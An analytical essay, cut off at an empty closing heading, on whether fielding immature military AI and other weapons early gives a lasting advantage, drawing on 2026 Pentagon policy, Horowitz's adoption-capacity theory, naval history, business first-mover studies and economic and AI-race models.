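# Does Fielding Immature Military Technology First Give a Lasting Advantage?

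## The claim that speed wins

States have often put new weapons into service before they worked well, believing that whoever has a technology first will gain a lead and keep it. The state that goes first is the first mover. A fast follower lets another state go first and then quickly adopts the technology, often in a better version. The leaders of the US defence department are now applying the belief in going first to artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2026 they have ordered the armed forces to field AI faster and accept more risk.

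Suppose an army has software that picks out attack drones from camera and radar feeds. In trials it is right about nine times in ten. Nobody is sure what causes the errors, which may come from rain, a type of drone that the developers never saw, or a tired operator who misreads the screen. The army can give the software to its units this month or test it for another six months. If it fields the software now, the units get some protection and start to learn what the software can do. They may also shoot down their own drones, and the enemy gets an early look at how the defence works. If the army waits, it will probably have better software, but its units will go six months without any. The choice depends on how much the army would gain by fielding the software six months earlier, and that depends a good deal on how soon the enemy can copy it or find a way round it.

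### Fielding, testing and lasting advantage

People who argue about this often confuse invention, demonstration, fielding and military innovation. Invention is making a new device or method. Demonstration is showing that it can work, usually with its makers present. Fielding is giving it to operational units for real use. Military innovation is a change in how a force organizes and fights that makes it more effective, and a force can field a lot of equipment without innovating. The army with the drone software would be innovating if it gave every platoon a drone-defence team and let that team fire without asking headquarters. Pentagon officials make a similar distinction. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on counter-drone equipment, which includes the principle that delivering a system does not count as success until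 operators have the people, permissions and training to use it lawfully and safely.

An immature technology works in part, but its reliability, production, upkeep or method of use is still unsettled. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The drone software might be reliable on a clear day over a test range but not robust in sleet. Known weaknesses seem to be common in military AI projects. In a survey by Congress's auditor, reported in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of ten projects said that their teams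 had identified risks in operational use.

Militaries look for such weaknesses with two kinds of test. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, mostly under controlled conditions and one feature at a time. In operational testing, ordinary users try it under realistic conditions, with bad weather, broken radio links and a simulated enemy, to find out whether it would work in war. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists causes of failure that show why a force wants both. Developmental testers can hope to find coding errors and malfunctions, but failures between human and machine, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks tend to appear only when real users and an opponent take part.

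According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a small Pentagon office for unmanned systems is responsible for developmental testing of the newest American autonomous systems, and a joint task force is responsible for their operational testing, training and deployment.

As a working definition, an advantage is lasting if it survives the rival's first serious attempts to copy or counter it. A countermeasure is any equipment or tactic the enemy devises to blunt a particular weapon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Project Agincourt, the effort to build a new Autonomous Warfare Command, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army beat the French with the longbow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) points out that France won the war in the end,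 around 1453. The longbow was also not new in 1415, since English archers had used it to great effect at Crécy in 1346. Agincourt is evidence that the English had a large edge on one day, but judging whether that edge lasted requires looking at how the French dealt with archers afterwards.

### How an AI model gets into a military system

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, compares each output with the one the developers want and adjusts the parameters slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers train the most capable general-purpose models at any date, known as frontier models, first on huge collections of text and other data, and then on smaller, chosen sets so that the models follow instructions or do a narrower job well.

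According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, most AI systems are static, meaning their parameters usually don't change after deployment, while a smaller class, continual-learning systems, keep updating from new data.

Early use does not by itself improve a static model. Military units produce operational data, meaning records from systems in real use, but these records change the model only if somebody collects them, gets permission to use them, marks which outputs were wrong and retrains the model. It is easier to apply experience in other ways. Engineers can rewrite the model's standing instructions or change which documents it can search, and operators can learn when to distrust it. Some rules also limit the flow of data on purpose. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance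 that took effect in September 2026 allows AI coding services for proprietary software only if the supplier guarantees by contract that it will not train public or outside models on government data and prompts.

Getting a commercial model into a military system takes several more steps. Technicians install it on an approved network, and a security official grants an Authorization to Operate, the formal permission to run software there. Engineers connect the model to maps, sensor feeds or databases and set limits on what it may do. Testers then test the whole system, and users learn to work with it. When the developer releases a new version, much of this has to happen again. Swapping in the new version may be quick, but it can fail where the old one did not, so the earlier test results only partly apply.

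Continual learning makes testing harder. According to an article in Homeland Security News Wire, developers can run a static system through known scenarios and measure its weaknesses before deployment, but the certification of an adaptive system may become uncertain once the system meets conditions the tests did not include. An enemy can also use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort the data the system learns from.

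### The memo of 9 January 2026

The fullest official statement of the case for speed is the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. (The Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary name under an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.) In the strategy, Hegseth told commanders to make the armed forces "AI-first" and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", from a programme for testing swarm tactics to one that gives three million staff access to commercial models. The intended users were due to give the first demonstrations within six months. Alongside its exhortation, the strategy contains four claims that evidence could support or contradict.

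One claim is about risk. Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. The memo doesn't define the phrase, so it could cover anything from a model that pursues the wrong goal to one that makes ordinary mistakes. In testable form, the claim is that a force that fields systems late loses more lives, battles or deterrence than it would have lost through the faults of systems fielded early. Hegseth gave no estimate of either loss.

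The claim about learning is that the side that learns faster wins. Hegseth called for the department to "weaponize learning speed" and to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Cycle time is roughly the time between a force noticing a problem and its units having the fix. Small teams are to give AI tools to operators, gather feedback within days and push out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. If the claim is right, a force with a shorter cycle should pull ahead of a rival with similar technology and stay ahead. The claim would be weaker if a force with a short cycle learned the wrong lessons, or if its rival learned the same lessons by watching.

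Hegseth listed computing power, model innovation, capital markets and operational data from two decades of military and intelligence operations among the country's "core asymmetric advantages". He said the data were of a kind "that no other military can replicate". They give a lasting advantage only if rivals cannot obtain equivalent records and the records are useful in the next war, whoever the enemy is. Hegseth added that the data are worthless if developers and operators cannot get at them, so he gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office power to direct the release of data to cleared users. Anyone who refuses one of the office's requests must justify the refusal within seven days.

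The last of the four is worded as an order. The Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and this is to be a "primary procurement criterion". The order makes sense only if models go out of date so quickly that one a few months old is a real handicap, and if a month is long enough to install and check a new one.

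Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The board can waive non-statutory requirements, which the department set in its own directives and instructions rather than Congress in law, and can pass other obstacles up for immediate resolution. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers, along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive the operational tests that federal law requires for the largest weapons programmes. But much of what governs a software update or a newly installed model is department policy, which the board can waive on a plain reading of the memo.

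### NSPM-11 and the directive on autonomous weapons

President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Like Hegseth's memo, its section on adoption favours speed. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and make frontier models broadly available "without delay". The section on assurance could slow deployment. It requires that all AI the agencies adopt be designed to be reliable, robust, steerable (its builders can shape its internal behaviour towards set objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct it), and it calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also requires suppliers to get government approval before materially modifying a system that troops depend on. Trump gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods. The order contains no rule for when a test takes longer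 than a commander wants to wait, and its effect depends on which barriers somebody judges to be unnecessary.

Trump also gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The official notice of that revision, reprinted by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the directive's core as unchanged and listed extensive testing, reviews and management oversight as conditions for approving any weapon system.

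In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day timetable allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He also warned that an adversary might trigger incidents by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. A limited search of public sources up to early December found no updated directive, which is weak evidence that none exists. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets and did not disclose the change. It became public only in June, when Bloomberg reported it in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

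### Why officials hold this view

The officials' best argument is probably that delay also kills people. Nobody investigates an approval that came three months late, whereas a faulty weapon leaves physical evidence and leads to a report. To correct this imbalance, Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Testing continues under the memo, but where tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers issue interim or time-limited permission so that units can use a system while the paperwork is completed. Each service must also use test results that another has already obtained.

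Officials can also cite the war in Ukraine, where drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Ukraine turned to drones because it was short of conventional armour and aircraft. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said when he announced the new command. According to the revised targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems.

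The commercial pace of AI gives officials another reason to move quickly. Hegseth described frontier models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, a slow approval process can leave soldiers with an older model that makes more mistakes than the newer one awaiting approval, and faster approval would then be safer. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a department official also said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. It is less clear how long that will remain true, since the April doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

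Finally, they expect the lead to last. NSPM-11 promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", and Hegseth wrote of building on a lead that the United States already has. Neither document sets out the mechanism in one place, but one can piece it together. Fielding a system early means more use, which produces feedback and data for improving models and tactics. The improvements then reach units before the enemy has adapted to the old versions. On this view, early problems are worth accepting because a rival with nothing in service has no such experience to learn from.

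## Theories of why some military leads last

The Pentagon's argument is mostly about what the leading force would do with its head start. How long a head start lasts also depends on rivals, who have copied some military innovations within a few years and others hardly at all. The best-known explanation of this difference is the adoption-capacity theory of Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organization that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. If an innovation demands a lot of either, few other states adopt it, and those that do are late.

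### Money and organization

Horowitz calls the money required financial intensity. It depends mainly on unit cost (the price of one more ship or missile) and partly on whether the technology has commercial uses. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) gives the railway as an example. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops much faster. But merchants also wanted to ship goods quickly, so companies built dense networks in many countries, and no army could stay ahead in railways for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian customers and are expensive and complicated to make, and very few states have managed to copy them.

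The organizational side is harder to pin down. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, describes organizational capital as the part of military strength that isn't technology (doctrine, education and training), which a force can draw on when the way of fighting changes. Nobody can observe this directly, so he uses three stand-ins:

- **Research effort.** A force that spends more on experiments should find it easier to change. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz takes this from budget data.
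- **Age.** Older organizations have more layers of approval and more people whose careers depend on the existing methods. For states, Horowitz counts the years since the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost, presumably because either one shakes a military up.
- **Breadth of the critical task.** This is what a force thinks it is for. A force that confuses its goal with its usual method will struggle to adopt a different method. Horowitz's example is the US Army in Vietnam, whose attachment to overwhelming firepower led it into search-and-destroy missions and body counts and made counterinsurgency harder to learn.

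Once a first mover has shown what an innovation can do, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, other states have to respond by trying to adopt it, looking for a counter, joining an alliance or staying neutral. Adoption succeeds only if a state has enough money and organizational capital for that particular innovation. Different combinations of the two lead to rather different predictions.

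| What the innovation demands | How it spreads | Who tends to gain | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much money, much reorganization | Very slowly, so leads are long | Rich states that can also reorganize | Aircraft carriers |
| Much money, little reorganization | Slowly, until the cost falls | The existing great powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Little money, much reorganization | Unevenly, because older organizations hold back | Newer and more flexible forces | Suicide bombing |
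| Little of either | Quickly, so leads are short | Nobody for long | None |

Horowitz puts battleships in the middle on both counts.

Innovations that require a lot of reorganization give long leads, but large, successful forces tend to handle them badly. So when a long lead is available, a military other than the current leader may gain it.

A reviewer for the Yale Review of International Studies worries that Horowitz's theory may be circular. Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first mover had, so a state could count as capable because it succeeded. He tries to avoid this by measuring capacity as it stood just before the innovation appeared. The reviewer also objects that the theory leaves out how badly a state wants the weapon. North Korea is very poor and built nuclear weapons anyway, while South Korea gave up its programme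 once it had American nuclear protection.

### The aircraft carrier

Britain completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters to help battleships find and hit the enemy. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship, and they worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with striking power of its own. Britain gained little from having the equipment first because other navies were ahead in working out how to use it.

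Horowitz attributes this to the navy's commitment to the battleship. That is probably only part of the explanation, since the government had merged the navy's air service into the new Royal Air Force in 1918, and the Admiralty did not regain full control of its aircraft until 1939. This was also an organizational obstacle, but a different one from defining the task too narrowly. The British also learned, and in November 1940 a small force of their carrier aircraft disabled three Italian battleships in harbour at Taranto.

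Japan's experience shows why money also matters. Six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and four of them sank at the Battle of Midway six months later. Japan had adopted carrier warfare about as well as anyone, but it could not replace ships and trained aircrew nearly as fast as the United States could.

The American lead in carriers has lasted since the Second World War. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz judged in his 2018 article that China's navy, after about two decades of work, was only just becoming competent at it. China has since put a third carrier into service. The hard part is getting the ship, the aircraft and the rest of the fleet to work together, which a rival cannot easily learn from photographs.

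However, slow copying doesn't prove that an advantage is lasting in the sense used here, because the advantage must also survive countermeasures. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, quotes his observation that most countries have much preferred to counter the carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles than to adopt it. Adoption-capacity theory explains fairly well why they did not copy the carrier, but it explains less about how soon the missiles become good enough to keep carriers away. Adoption may also look slow partly because of how Horowitz defines it. The Yale reviewer complains that his standard for successful adoption is so high that even France's Charles de Gaulle, a nuclear-powered carrier with catapults, does not meet it.

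### The Royal Navy as follower and first mover

For much of the nineteenth century, the Royal Navy deliberately let other navies adopt new technology first. It owned the world's largest fleet, so it had the most to lose from any invention that made existing warships obsolete. It could also rely on the world's largest shipbuilding industry to catch up. In 1859 France launched Gloire, a wooden warship covered in iron plates. Britain responded about a year later with HMS Warrior, which was larger and faster and had an iron hull, and then went on to build more ironclads than France could. This fast following worked because ships take years to build in plain view and because no war with France broke out before Britain caught up.

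Admiral John Fisher, the navy's professional head, reversed the policy with HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906. It had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns, and steam turbines made it faster than any of them. The ship also made Britain's large stock of existing battleships second-rate. Fisher argued that waiting would no longer protect the old fleet, because American and Japanese designers were already working on ships with a main armament of big guns.

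Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in October 1909, so Britain's lead was just under three years. According to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Horowitz concludes that the jump in technology helped newer naval powers such as Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because they had no huge outdated fleet to remake or abandon. Britain was still ahead in August 1914, with about 20 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 13, but this seems to be more the result of eight years of heavy building than of having been first.

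Dreadnought is also weak evidence about immature technology, because the ship worked. We can learn something from it about going first, but rather little about doing so with a weapon that still has serious faults.

### The dispute over the statistics

Because a few navies are a small sample, Horowitz also tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. He treats suicide bombing as a military innovation because it forced groups to change how they recruited and trained. It cost little but was demanding for the organization, so younger groups should have adopted it more readily. The evidence seemed to fit this prediction. Long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it. Al-Qaeda, which had no operational habits to unlearn in the mid-1990s, sent operatives to study with the Lebanese group Hezbollah and then used the method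 in 1998.

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli reworked the analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case does not support the theory once the research design is corrected. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they responded point by point in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

Their most damaging objection is that Horowitz calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group founded in 1983 that fell apart within a year counted as 23 years old, so the variable records when a group began rather than how long it lasted. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of them may have formed with the tactic already in mind. Horowitz answered that the founding date is what matters, since the theory's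 core prediction is that groups founded before the tactic's debut in the early 1980s would be less likely to adopt it than later ones. He also tried a new measure of age and, in one model, dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis seem to have the stronger argument. They replied that groups founded later had also seen more suicide attacks to imitate, so his result could come from exposure rather than flexibility.

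The two sides also disagreed about group size. The Gillis thought the number of members was a better guide to rigidity than age, and found that larger groups were no less likely to adopt and in some models more likely. Horowitz said that size has no place in his theory and that the Gillis' size bands were too coarse, since they put groups of 100 and 1,000 members in the same band. The Gillis pointed to a footnote in his original article that suggests size might turn out to matter if the data were available.

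Some groups that did not adopt the tactic may not have wanted to. Horowitz had assumed that all terrorist groups would be interested because they are under constant threat. The Gillis argued that groups facing stronger armies have more reason to turn to suicide attacks, and they measured this by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. When they included this measure, the theory's key variable was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations, which have little to do with tanks, and that the vehicle data stop in 2001. The Gillis conceded that their measure is imperfect, but they counted about 77% of suicide attacks as aimed at security or political targets, which are generally well protected.

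The Gillis have weakened Horowitz's largest statistical test, but they do not claim that organization is unimportant, and in separate work they have used his ideas to explain the slow spread of drone warfare. His theory now rests mainly on the naval and nuclear cases, where it is easy to find an organizational explanation once one knows how things turned out. It is still a sensible guide to what to look for. With AI, too, it will be hard to tell whether a rival cannot field a system or does not want to, since it may simply think the system isn't worth having yet.

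### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Horowitz built his theory around fairly distinct innovations, each centred on a ship or a bomb. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, starts from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which are used almost everywhere. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading such technologies through the whole economy, and that inventing them or dominating the newest industry matters less. Germany was strongest in the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. This required many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant scientists.

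In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument to armed forces, with electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect military effectiveness broadly, after a long delay, and largely through indirect gains in productivity. They also expect it to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Horowitz takes a similar view in his 2018 article, where he compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine and says that his theory needs some adaptation to cover AI.

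If Ding and Dafoe are right, fielding one AI tool six months before a rival probably matters very little, because most of the benefit comes years later, from many uses together. But starting early on training people, cleaning up data and connecting systems could matter a good deal, since a rival cannot buy the results of that work. Hegseth's January strategy treats adoption rates as decisive, which is close to Ding's view. It also includes a deadline for new models and a six-month demonstration, and it is less clear that either does much to spread a technology through a force of millions.

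### What business research found

Economists and marketing scholars have much more data on first movers than military historians do. *First-Mover Advantages*, by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery (1988), traces the pioneer's edge to three sources. A pioneer can get ahead in technology through patents or practice in making the product, acquire scarce assets such as the best sites or materials, and win customers who later find it troublesome to switch. The paper also lists advantages for latecomers, who can copy at lower cost, wait until it is clear what works, exploit a change in technology, or benefit from the pioneer's reluctance to abandon its early investments.

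Some of this carries over to war. Practice obviously does, and scarce assets might include advanced chips or good engineers. Switching costs protect a company's sales by making it harder for customers to leave, but this mostly doesn't carry over because an enemy is not a customer. In war, the force that bought the early version is the one that finds it hard to switch, so it may get stuck with a poor design.

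*Pioneer Advantage*, by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis (1993), traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through publications from the time each product appeared. It found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that they were the current leaders in only 11% of categories. The firms that led while a market was first growing did far better over the long run, and they had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Chux disposable nappies, for example, had been on sale since the 1930s, though many people think of Pampers as the first. Studies before the 1990s had tended to find that pioneers held market shares close to 30%. Golder and Tellis suspected survivorship bias, because the earlier researchers had surveyed businesses that were still operating, which left out failed pioneers and let successful latecomers describe themselves as pioneers.

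Military history probably has the same bias. Dreadnought gave its name to a type of battleship, but far fewer people have heard of HMS Captain, a radical British turret ship that capsized in 1870, a few months after entering service, killing more than 470 men. The comparison with business has limits, because a company can wait 13 years to enter a market, whereas a state that waits to adopt a technology may lose a war in the meantime.

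### Horowitz's two scenarios for AI

In his 2018 article Horowitz did not predict whether AI would give long or short leads. He set out the conditions for each.

If the AI that matters to armed forces is close to what companies build for ordinary customers, it spreads quickly, because firms sell it abroad, competitors imitate it, and researchers publish their methods and code. Google, for example, released TensorFlow, its software for building AI, to the public in 2015. Countries such as Singapore, Germany and Brazil could then become leaders or at least fast followers. When everyone has systems of about the same quality, states compete on how many they have and how well they organize their forces around the technology.

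Leads would last longer in the other scenario, where the important uses have no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, may need hardening against hacking and deception before a military can rely on it. Leads would also last longer if training the best models took so much computing power that only the richest companies and states could afford it. Competition would then narrow to a few powers such as the United States, China and Russia, and a leading power that failed to adapt would lose more.

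Computing power can either prolong a lead or shorten it, though. Training a model takes a great deal of hardware, but running it takes much less, and the finished model is software that others can copy or steal.

In 2026 the conditions for rapid diffusion hold for the models themselves. Companies build them for commercial customers, and Hegseth's order to have the latest ones in use within 30 days of public release depends on this. Any military can also download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and run them on its own machines. The computing condition holds for training the most capable models, which only a few companies can afford, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. The restrictions may slow China's training of new models, but they do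 much less to stop a military from using existing ones.

The conditions for a longer lead hold best for what a military adds to the model and a rival can't download, such as connections to sensors and weapons, classified data, protection against deception, and units that have learned to work with it. Horowitz expects leading militaries to struggle with these additions. In 2018 he was already worried that the US Navy had chosen to buy a drone to refuel its piloted jets, rather than develop a stealthy armed aircraft from the X-47B, a prototype drone that could take off from a carrier and land on one by itself.

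## How to measure what a head start is worth

Horowitz's theory gives a rough idea of which innovations rivals will be slow to copy. It is less help to an army deciding whether to field a particular system now or in six months. To compare the two choices, the army has to estimate some dates. One is when it will have the system in effective use at scale, with enough working copies and trained users to affect a battle. The others are when the rival will copy the system, when the rival will counter it, and when something newer will make it obsolete. The useful lead ends on the earliest of those three:

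*Useful lead = earliest of (copy, counter, obsolescence) − effective use at scale*

If the result is negative, there is no useful lead. A long lead can also be worth little, because an edge over a rival matters only if there is a war or a crisis while it lasts:

*Value = chance of a conflict during the lead × size of the edge − cost of failures*

Losses from failures include accidents, friendly fire and repairs. The chance of a war and the size of the edge are both guesses, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out which assumptions determine the answer.

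### An invented example

All the numbers here are invented. If the army in the earlier example fields its drone-spotting software now, it needs 18 months to reach effective scale, because units keep finding faults that engineers must correct at hundreds of sites. The enemy sees the system at once and has a counter by month 24, which leaves a useful lead of 6 months.

If the army tests for six months first, its engineers fix the worst faults on a few prototypes. Equipping and training the units then takes only nine months, so the army reaches scale at month 15. The enemy first sees the system in month 6 and still needs two years to counter it, so the useful lead is 15 months, from month 15 to month 30.

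Suppose the chance of war is 1% a month. The chance that war starts during the lead is then about 6% if the army fields the technology now and 14% if it tests first. Suppose also that having the lead in a war is worth 100 points, and that failures subtract 3 points if the army fields now and 1 point if it tests first. Fielding now is then worth about 3 points (6 − 3), and testing first is worth about 13 (14 − 1).

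This result depends on the assumptions that testing saves rework later and that the enemy starts work on a counter only after seeing the system. The table shows the result without these assumptions.

| Does testing save rework? | When does the rival respond? | Lead if fielded now | Lead if tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 9 months | 24 months after first seeing it | 6 months | 15 months |
| No | 24 months after first seeing it | 6 months | 6 months |
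| Yes, 9 months | Month 24 whatever happens | 6 months | 9 months |
| No | Month 24 whatever happens | 6 months | None |

Fielding now gives the longer lead only if the test takes longer than the rework time it saves plus the delay it adds to the rival's response. In the last row, the test saves no rework and does not delay the rival, so six months of testing shortens the lead by six months. A fixed date for the rival's response is realistic if the rival is already working on the same idea or has stolen the plans. The date of obsolescence can also be fixed, since an army does not control when a company releases a better model.

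In the second row, both leads last six months, but one runs from month 18 to month 24 and the other from month 24 to month 30. A state that expects a war within two years should prefer the earlier lead.

The calculation so far leaves out the value of the months before the system reaches scale, when some units already have a version that partly works. Fielding now gives 18 months of this partial use, against nine if the army tests first. In the third row, that makes fielding now the better choice if a partly working system is worth more than a third of a finished one. In the first row, it does so only if the faulty version is better than the finished one. But an army already at war may not last until month 15, and it would be right to care most about the first few months, when only the early version is available. War may also shorten the enemy's two years to weeks.

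### Models of when to adopt

Economists have studied a similar choice that companies face about when to adopt a new technology. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) traces the work on rivalry to a 1981 model by Jennifer Reinganum, in which two firms can adopt a technology that becomes cheaper to install over time. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the second follows, partly by taking its rival's business. Reinganum assumed that each firm commits to a date in advance, and in her model the first mover ends up better off.

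Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, assume the firms can watch each other and change their plans. If one firm intends to adopt in year five and would gain by being first, the other can adopt just before it. The first firm can then plan to adopt earlier still, and this continues until adoption is so early, and so expensive, that going first is worth no more than going second. If two states behaved like this, each might field a system earlier than it would like in order to forestall the other, and the one that went first would be no better off than the other. The result holds for two rivals but not generally for more. If the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may instead wait and adopt late.

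In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the technology works properly from the day it appears, and only its cost changes. In *Better Late Than Early*, Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993) assume that quality improves for as long as a firm waits. Under some conditions the firms still race to be first, but under others one firm enters early with a poor product and has the market to itself for a while, and the other enters later with a better product and earns more overall. This seems closer to the case of immature weapons, but part of the mechanism doesn't apply to them. In the paper's worked example, customers vary in how much they care about quality, and both firms earn more when their products differ more, because they compete less on price. An army with the worse weapon doesn't benefit when the enemy's weapon is much better.

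Uncertainty is another reason to wait. In one of the models Hoppe surveys, a firm receives good and bad signals about a technology and adopts it only when confident enough that it will be profitable. In another, the first adopter reveals to everyone how good the technology is, so each firm would prefer that another go first. *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe-Wewetzer 2000), an earlier paper by the same economist, examines this kind of advantage for the follower. When rivals can learn this way, being first is worth less than it looks, because the leader pays to try the technology and its rival also gets the results. Waiting has a drawback too, since in some of these models a good technology may never be adopted.

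Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions a firm with a tiny head start can make its competitors give up. This depends on whether a firm that is behind can leapfrog the leader. However, military competition usually has no finish line, unlike a patent race.

### Races that trade safety for speed

In the models so far, a firm that adopts too early mostly hurts itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, and less safety improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding disaster. A team's "enmity" measures how bad it considers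 a rival's victory, and a team with maximum enmity considers it as bad as the disaster. Each team has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, which gives the others a reason to do the same. The race ends when one team wins, and that team takes the whole prize.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Each can use it now or wait until it can do so more safely. The first to succeed gets a decisive strategic advantage, which ends the game, but a disaster would be worse for both than losing. If the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile laggard that is close behind is more dangerous, because it has a real chance of winning, but only by cutting corners on safety. In that case, the shared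 risk falls if the laggard catches up. In the model, making a technology somewhat safer can also backfire, by tempting states to use versions they would otherwise have left alone.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which players earn a small benefit at each step and a large prize for finishing first, and shows that the value of cutting corners depends heavily on the size of that prize. Suppose cutting corners makes a player 1.5 times as fast but carries some risk of losing everything. When the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, two players are both better off cutting corners only if that risk is below about 33%. But a player who cuts corners against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so the practice spreads through the population at any risk below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, nearly everyone cuts corners even though everyone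 would do better if all were careful. When the race is so long that the steps matter more than the finish, careful players generally do better if the risk or the chance of being caught is high enough.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated that three AI companies racing each other would take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI better than any human scientist, compared with 69 months under a common rule. He attributes much of the difference to competition for a commercial prize. However, he took the 18-month figure from someone else's scenario and then chose how strongly the prize motivates the companies so that his model would match it. The result shows how strongly a prize would have to motivate companies to produce such a race, but it is weaker evidence that the prize exists.

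All these races become less dangerous if being first is worth less. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) concede that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, and that companies would then have less reason to skimp on safety. They also point out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. This seems to describe most military software better, unless, as some believe, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would end the race for good.

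### An experiment on falling behind

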